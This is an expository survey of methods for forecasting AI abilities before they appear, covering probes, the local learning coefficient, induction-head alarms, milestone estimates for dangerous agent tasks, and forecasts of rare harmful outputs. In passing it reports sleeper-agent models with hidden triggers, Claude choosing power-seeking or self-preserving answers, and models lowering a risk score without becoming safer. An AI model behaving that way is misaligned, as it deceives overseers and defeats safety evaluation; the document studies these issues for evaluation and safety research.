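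Rankings like these don't show when, or whether, an ability will arrive, because two models can be in the right order when neither can do the task. Patel and colleagues' most relevant test for early warning followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The typical error using their proxy was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. They didn't try to forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tasks, where small and partly trained models often have indistinguishable scores. They cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of formulas for predicting task scores extrapolate reliably.

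### Models that reason before they answer

Log-probability is easiest to use when the answer directly follows the question. Many current models first write a long piece of reasoning, which differs from one attempt to the next. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every piece of reasoning *z* that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(*z* | question) × P(answer | question, *z*)

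When a model reasons before answering, there are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum the probability of the correct answer over all of them. Scoring the answer directly after the question avoids this sum, but it tests the model without its reasoning, and most of its ability may depend on that reasoning.

An evaluator can instead sample several chains of reasoning and measure the probability of the right answer after each one. Suppose that probability is 99% in the 2 of 100 samples where the reasoning succeeds, and 0.1% in the other 98. The average is 2.1%, close to the 2% success rate found by counting correct answers. After reasoning, a model usually gives one answer a very high probability, so averaging the probabilities adds little to counting. Averaging the log-probabilities gives the equivalent of about 0.1%, because the 98 failures dominate the average. The two averages could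 move in opposite directions as a model improves.

The methods of Koh and Patel avoid this difficulty by scoring a fixed piece of expert reasoning. But a model that solves the problem in a different way may score poorly, and a model may score well because it can easily follow each step given the earlier ones, even if it can't find the first step. Someone also has to supply a solution, which is a serious obstacle if no expert has solved the task or if nobody should write the solution down.

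Outside evaluators may have access only to a model's written output. The proxies of Patel and colleagues require token probabilities from the model under test, though not from the expert who writes the solution, so the expert can be a person or a closed model. Fitting an emergence law requires even more access, including permission to fine-tune and a series of checkpoints with known pretraining loss. Repeated sampling needs only the output, but it can miss large improvements. Suppose a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 50%, and its successor gives each token 60%. The chance of writing exactly that answer rises from about 1 in a million to 1 in 27,000. A developer can measure this 38-fold improvement by running each model over the answer once, but an outsider who samples each model a thousand times will almost certainly see no successes from either.

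## Forecasting an ability from probes and internal measures

Besides token probabilities, developers can examine a model's activations, which may contain information about the right answer that barely affects the probability that the model writes it. They can use a probe to detect that information, and other internal measures to track how the activations or weights change as the model learns.

### Training and checking a probe

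Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell working programs from broken ones. The evaluator runs the model over several thousand programs, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each program by whether it works. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the probe's weights and the constant *b* until working programs get high scores and broken ones get low scores. The model doesn't change. If the probe then does well on programs it hasn't seen, the layer contains information about whether a program works.

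However, the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label, such as the length of the program. A flexible enough probe can even learn the task itself. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract.

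Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. The evaluator trains a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorizing, and subtracts the second probe's accuracy from the first's. The difference is the first probe's selectivity. Accuracies of 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones give a selectivity of 5 points, which is weaker evidence than the 30 points given by 85% and 55%. Another baseline is a probe trained on a network with random weights.

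To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can delete it and run the remaining layers. If **w** is the probe's list of weights and **h** the list of activations, the edited activations are

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

This removes the one direction the probe reads. If the model then gets worse at the task, that direction probably mattered. If it does not get worse, the model may have a second copy elsewhere, as with the duplicate induction heads described earlier.

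According to Barez and colleagues, the directions that encode a piece of information drift during training, so a probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. An evaluator monitoring a training run therefore has to train a new probe at each checkpoint, which requires labeled examples of the ability.

### Answers that a model never writes

The best evidence that activations can contain more information than the output comes from factual questions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output or from a probe.

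One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones made eight pairs. Output probability ranked the right answer higher in three of the pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, although its top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

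Averaged over all models and question types, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama 3. For 9% of questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Repeated failure is therefore evidence that a model rarely produces the right answer, but a probe can still identify that answer from the model's activations.

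Ranking answers is easier than producing them, though, and the gap has limited practical value. Using the probe to pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever the model had failed to produce it would have raised accuracy to 32.0%. The probe had also trained on labeled answers to other questions of the same four types, so some of its skill may come from that training rather than from the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show whether hidden knowledge later turns into correct answers.

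Probes have a weaker record on reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained a probe on a model's activations just after it read a question to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe did better than chance on trivia, but the signal was harder to find on math problems.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tested whether probes succeed before models do, using six small transformers trained on eight tasks, such as copying, addition and multiplication. It counted an ability as acquired once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before that, probes could already extract much of the answer. In the smallest model, a probe correctly predicted 76% of the tokens in multiplication answers, while the model got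 44% of whole answers right.

These two numbers are closer than they look, because one counts tokens and the other counts whole answers. If each digit of a three-digit answer has a 76% chance of being right, the whole answer is right 44% of the time, which matches the model's accuracy. The copying task gives better evidence of a gap. The probe got 81% of tokens right, which would make about 35% of five-token answers correct, but the model got none right. Billa also found that probes did well on comparing two numbers even when the model's weights were random, so success on that task mainly reflects what the probe can learn.

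### How much room the weights have

The local learning coefficient is an internal measure that doesn't require choosing what information to look for. It describes how much the weights can vary around their current values without raising the loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls it a measure of how broad a basin is, where the basin is a valley in the loss landscape with the current solution at the bottom.

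Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the loss stays within ε as long as *w* is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range is ε^(1/4) on either side and λ is 1/4. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first range tenfold but the second only about threefold. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights have a lot of freedom, and a high one that the solution depends on many weights having fairly exact values.

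Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers estimate λ by starting from a checkpoint and making many small, noisy training steps, with a penalty for moving too far away. They average the loss over those steps and compare it with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = *n*β × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. The more freedom the weights have, the less the loss rises.

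The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With *n* examples, and leaving out smaller terms, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ log *n*

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. A Bayesian learner favors the simple solution until it has about 43,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

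In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient's curve went flat. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. A smaller transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt also went through stages, first learning the best answer that ignored the examples and then learning to use them. Other random seeds gave similar divisions.

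Researchers found all these matches after the fact. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before placing the boundaries, then looked for changes in the model within each stage. Barez and colleagues say nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Billa tracked the coefficient in the smallest of the six transformers and found no distinct change before abilities appeared.

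### The order in which skills appear

If every model learned skills in the same order, a developer could estimate which skills a model would learn next without understanding its internal workings. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order is the same across language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as capitalizing or translating a word, and 38 combined simple tasks, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

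The tasks emerged in a similar order across models. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning and many of the combined tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three it emerged before both.

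The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as the point where a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this definition is misleading, since a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score very early. In the main result, skills that a model never learned all tied for last place, so two models could agree partly because they failed at the same tasks. Some tests were also very small, with only 12 questions for each basic logic task.

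Liu and colleagues then tried to predict a combined task's whole learning curve from the model's activations. For each task, they averaged the activations just before a correct answer, or in one model the outputs of selected attention heads, to get a list of numbers that represents the task, called a function vector. They predicted the combined task's curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across the nine models tested, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over training, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. They accounted for 99% of the variation on the task of translating French into English and capitalizing the result. The average error rose by 13.5 percentage points when the predictions were based only on simple tasks.

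The method estimates a task's accuracy at a given step using the other tasks' accuracy at that same step, so it doesn't predict future accuracy. It also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so nobody could build a function vector for an ability the model doesn't have yet. Liu and colleagues left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, which were the plateaus that could have produced false alarms. Most of these tasks involved spelling a word backwards, which models almost never managed.

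### A forecast with dates

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most direct test of using an internal measure to forecast an ability. Howe used the previous-token head, which supplies induction heads with the information they need, as a warning sign for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Howe scored each forecasting rule on how well it ordered the runs, how early it fired and how often it fired in runs where induction never appeared.

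The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated at varying distances. Howe counted induction as present when repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats (about seven times as much probability on the right token) at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when an attention head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10.

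Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to acquire the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarms came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the time it took to appear, and the lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps and in at least one run it fired after induction had appeared, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good, and calls this a design mistake. Early gains in copying itself, a graded measure of the ability, did not predict when induction would appear (correlation −0.03).

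Howe turned the alarm into a dated forecast by using 15 of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, which contained the true step in all 15 of the other runs. This is a modest improvement over a simpler forecast. Someone could have named step 6,525 for every run before training began and never been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe also cites a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses settings such as batch size and context length to predict when induction heads will form. The formula predicts the same step for every seed, so only the internal measure could distinguish early runs from late ones.

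Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it in new settings. The interval contained the true step in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language of the same type.

### Runs that could never learn the ability

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 transformers that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same language without repeated passages, so induction would not have helped them predict the next token. The other five had a single layer, which is too few for induction heads. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe had expected false alarms, assuming that previous-token heads would form anyway. But in this language a model could predict the next token from the current one alone, so a previous-token head was useful only for predicting repeated passages.

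That made the test too easy, so Howe changed the language to make the next token also depend on the token before the current one. This made previous-token heads useful whether or not anything repeated. In ten new runs where induction could not form, the simple rule raised ten false alarms, as Howe had predicted.

A combined rule did better. It fired only when the previous-token score and the graded copying score both passed their thresholds at the same evaluation.

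| Rule and language | Rank correlation | Median lead, in steps | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, first language | 0.977 | 50 | not given |
| Previous-token head, first language | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head, altered language | not given | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Combined rule, altered language | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

Howe wrote down the combined rule before running the test, so it was not adjusted to fit the results. It also gave no false alarms in the ten runs of the first language without repetition, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%. Howe's total of 33 blocked runs without a false alarm lowers that limit to about 9%, if the runs are typical of the ones that matter. The altered language is a reason to doubt that they are, because the simple rule had a perfect record until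 someone thought of a case where the precursor was useful for something else.

### Predictions that failed

The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the step size made the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 84% and a range of 74% to 90%. Howe then predicted induction by multiplying the alarm's step by 1.19, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe tested this rule at a new step size, and all five runs fell inside the interval. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable or whether it holds for other abilities.

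Howe's results from 466 grokking runs, on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, were less encouraging. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the network generalized, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. In fresh runs the lead was 18,000 steps. But the lead fell to zero when Howe changed the training method in ways that held the size of the weights fixed. These changes disrupted the same signals that had prevented false alarms.

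After the change, a simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more likely to raise false alarms on runs that resembled successful ones. Howe got 12,400 steps of warning by combining a probe with the known fact that grokking happens only when the weights are within a certain range of sizes. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

No rule kept false alarms at or below 5% on arithmetic. The blocked arithmetic runs had built the internal structure that goes with the ability but could not use it, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump. This is a serious problem for progress measures in general, because a network can form the complete structure and never gain the ability.

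Real language models provide some support for the precursor. Howe examined published checkpoints from three model families, and in each the previous-token head appeared before induction. OLMo-2 had the head but not induction after 1 billion tokens, and had both by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. Induction appeared at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia models, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they provide no test of whether the measure predicts differences in timing.

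The forecasting results so far cover only one ability in very small networks. Howe recorded predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, but no outside organization held the record.

### Measures that need no known mechanism

Howe's measure, like restricted and excluded loss in the grokking experiments, depends on a mechanism that researchers had already found in finished models. Nobody has identified a comparable circuit for most dangerous abilities. Howe accepts this objection and adds that a leading developer trains one large model at a time and has no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms.

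The second problem may be easier to solve. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material related to biological hazards. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The experiment tested a safeguard, but such models could also serve as blocked runs. A probe meant to detect a growing ability in hazardous biology should not detect one in these models.

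One way to answer the first objection is to use measures that don't require a known circuit, and some probes come close. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior, yet this direction separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. But the models already had the behavior, and the two states were so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them.

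Billa tested a more general measure called RankMe, which gives the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary:

RankMe = exp(−Σ *s*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction *i*. If the spread is equal over eight directions, RankMe is 8, and if it all lies along one, RankMe is 1. In all six transformers, it fell sharply early in training and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the low point always came before the model acquired the ability, which Billa counts as a 100% success rate.

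That figure means very little as a forecast. The fall happened in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task, so it was bound to precede any ability that took thousands of steps to learn. The fall did not predict which harder tasks the model would learn first. False alarms were also almost impossible to observe, since the models acquired the ability in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size.

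One of Billa's tests on real language models includes a model that failed to learn the task. On a logical deduction task, RankMe reached its low point at step 32 in two Pythia models, one with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. The larger model was at 0% accuracy through step 10,000 and reached 50% at step 143,000. The smaller one peaked at 28% and fell back to 4%. An alarm based on the collapse in RankMe would have gone off for both.

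Other general measures also have trouble distinguishing a coming ability from some other change. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports an internal signal that separated an image model training on very small batches from a normal one after 25 batches, when the difference in loss was still within the noise. The signal did not show whether the change was good or bad, and the small-batch model later scored higher on a measure of how well it grouped images. Howe tried a label-free measure based on the spectrum of a network's activity, and it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking. But in a confirmation test with new runs, it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's changes to the training method.

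General measures may be more useful for finding mechanisms than as a substitute for knowing them. Barez and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who estimated the local learning coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer. Heads with the same function had similar curves over training, although the researchers had not specified which functions to look for. They used the curves to find a previously undescribed circuit, which handles common sequences of tokens even when other tokens come between them. A researcher could then define a measure specific to such a circuit and test it on new runs, including blocked ones, as Howe did with previous-token heads. The separate estimates take a lot of compute, and so far researchers have made them only in toy models.

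## Estimating success on dangerous tasks that models still fail

Safety evaluators often test a language model as an agent, with software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. On a long dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers without help, every attempt may fail. An agent that never gets past the first step then scores zero, and so does one that usually fails at the last step. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, could in principle distinguish these two agents, but each attempt may take hours.

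A final score can also suggest the wrong weakness. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing something it needed to gain earlier in a security task, but intermediate checks showed that it had mostly failed to gain it.

### Giving credit for part of a task

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two ways to estimate success rates that are too low to observe. In the milestone method, evaluators

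1. divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order;
2. prepare a starting state for each milestone, with the earlier ones already complete;
3. run the agent several times from each starting state and record how often it passes;
4. multiply the pass rates together.

For *k* milestones,

P(success) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁)

where P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

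Suppose a task has five milestones, and the agent passes each one in 20 of 100 runs. The estimated success rate is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%. A hundred attempts at the whole task would have a 97% chance of producing no successes. The 500 shorter runs give an estimate with a relative error of about 45%. An evaluator would need roughly 15,000 attempts at the whole task to get the same relative error.

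The method also makes it easier to compare models. If a later model passes each milestone 40% of the time, its estimated success rate is 1.0%, which is 32 times higher. A hundred attempts at the whole task would still have a 36% chance of showing nothing, but nobody could miss the change from 20 passes to 40 at every milestone. (Step counts on cyber test networks, another form of partial credit, come up in the next section.)

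An agent that can't pass some milestone at all gives a product of zero. Phuong and colleagues then turn to their other method, expert best-of-N, which measures how much human help the agent needs. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes *N* possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. Picking the action in place *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i*+1)) bits of help. Converted back into a probability, the estimate for the whole task is

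P(success) ≈ Π 1/(*i*(*i*+1))

with one factor for each step. If the expert picks the actions in places 1, 3, 1 and 2, the factors are 1/2, 1/12, 1/2 and 1/6. The agent has needed 8.2 bits of help, and its estimated success rate is 1 in 288. Phuong and colleagues chose these factors partly because they add up to 1 over all possible places, as probabilities should.

### The estimates against measured success rates

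Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could already do at least occasionally, so that they could compare each estimate with a measured success rate. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every milestone 100 times. Each run at a later milestone began from one of the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used starting states written by people.

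The milestone method did well when Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted the right result at every milestone, in order. The measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. They then graded the same runs by the final answer alone, which is usually what matters. The milestone estimate was now too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate fell outside the interval. Two of those seven misses were small enough to be chance, but others were large. Five of the ten tasks show the range:

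| Task | Milestones | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Write a number-sequence program and reuse its output | 3 | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 2 | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

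The product comes out too low because it covers only one route to the goal. An agent may do the steps in another order, skip one, or find a solution that nobody planned for, and the milestone method counts none of these as successes. If the agent in the five-milestone example also had a 0.3% chance of succeeding by an unplanned shortcut, its true success rate would be about 0.33%, ten times the estimate. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on one another, and they expect the problem to be worse on complex tasks. When debugging a large program, for example, an agent can often fix the errors in several orders.

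The experiment provides little evidence about rare successes, which Phuong and colleagues designed the methods to estimate. Nine of the ten tasks had measured success rates of at least 25%. On the tenth, the model succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, and the milestone estimate was 30 times too low. Three successes are too few to measure the rate precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that big. Checking an estimate of 0.032% in the same way would take many thousands of full attempts.

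Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the measured rates, mainly because the formula multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2 at every step, even if every action the model suggests would make progress. On the doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but choosing its first suggestion eight times in a row gives an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing a greeting, could lower its estimate to that of a very hard one. Højmark and colleagues argue that, for this reason, no formula can turn bits of help into reliable success rates across tasks. A falling number of bits might still be informative when evaluators compare successive models on the same task, if the experts judge progress consistently.

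Statisticians have sounder ways to use help in measuring rare events, and Højmark and colleagues recommend trying them. One is importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for the change:

weight of an output = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters models' activations to make them refuse less, then corrects for the change. If the altered model writes a particular harmful answer 1% of the time and the original would write it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of a success. The method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting, which keeps the samples that have come closest to the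 rare event and generates new ones from them. Multilevel splitting wrongly estimated the rate as zero less often than the methods it was compared with.

These methods may not transfer easily to long tasks. Reducing refusals makes harmful answers more common when a model knows the answer but usually declines to give it. If an agent fails because it lacks a skill, evaluators would instead have to find an altered version of the agent that succeeds more often but still takes the same kinds of action as the original.

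### What forty failures can rule out

Even when every run fails, the results limit how likely success can be, as the earlier 3/*n* bound did for a single question. On a task with several stages, the limit also depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much difference this makes, using as an example a result from Phuong and colleagues, who had run two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unassisted runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of success in one complete attempt at below 1 in 2,700, but someone using the model could try many times.

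An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If the agent passes each milestone with probability *p*, the chance that it fails all 40 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which equals 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as 8.8% per milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of this from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In *B* attempts, there are *B* − 3 places where a run of four could end, so

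P(completion) ≤ (*B* − 3) × *p*⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A more exact calculation by computer extends the limit to 185.)

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. At the same 8.8% pass rate, it has a 0.8% chance of finishing within 10 attempts and a 1.2% chance within 11, so the same record supports a 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Over 169 attempts, the agent would pass about 15 milestones if the task had that many, and its chance of finishing the four-milestone task would be above 99.9%.

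More testing helps far less when agents keep their progress. For a four-milestone task and a risk limit of 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts different records would cover:

| Failures at each milestone, with no successes | Attempts covered if a failure restarts the task | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
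| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failures in total if each failure restarts the task, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Many real tasks fall between these two cases. When a command fails, an agent usually keeps a working program it has already written, but it may lose other things, such as a connection to another computer.

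All of these limits depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than its chance from the prepared starting state. The tests can't check this assumption, and it could be false if the agent's earlier work has left it with useful notes or tools that the prepared state lacks, or if it learns from its failures. The calculation also depends on the agent being unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal another way, an assumption that failed in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues.

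Attempts at different milestones may also succeed or fail together. For example, a task might have two milestones and a hidden condition that holds in 10% of cases. Every attempt succeeds when the condition holds and fails when it doesn't. Each milestone would then have a 10% pass rate when tested in fresh runs. Multiplying those rates, as if the attempts were independent, would give a 1% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10%.

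### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

For some dangerous behaviors, a single bad answer is enough to cause harm, and a model may give one to very few of the queries people send. An evaluation with 1,000 queries may find no harmful answers, even though 100,000 queries would produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures from queries that haven't produced any.

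They first estimate, for each query, the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small *p*. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm often falls in roughly a straight line:

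log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The worst of *n* queries should have a score that about one query in *n* exceeds, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting *Q*(*n*) back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst query.

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction, where *p* is the probability that the worst query produces the harmful answer. For example, if *p* is 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000, −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

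A large deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the fitted line to forecast this combined risk.

Their main test used requests for hazardous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 topics. To keep the test affordable, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast that probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

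Forecasts based on the highest scores were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If 72% of them were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by an average of about 3.5 orders or more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores.

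In another test, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, which gives a model instructions for a particular use. They forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the evaluation has made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases, their forecast for the worst prompt was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast.

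The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested forecasts on real prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment had only about eight times as many prompts as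 the evaluation.

The straight line can fail if the highest scores curve away from it at larger scales, or if the evaluation lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 will have about ten. Better curve fitting can't make up for the missing queries, because scores on ordinary queries may contain almost no information about the unusual ones.

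Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. However, the training needs examples of the rare queries that cause failures. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

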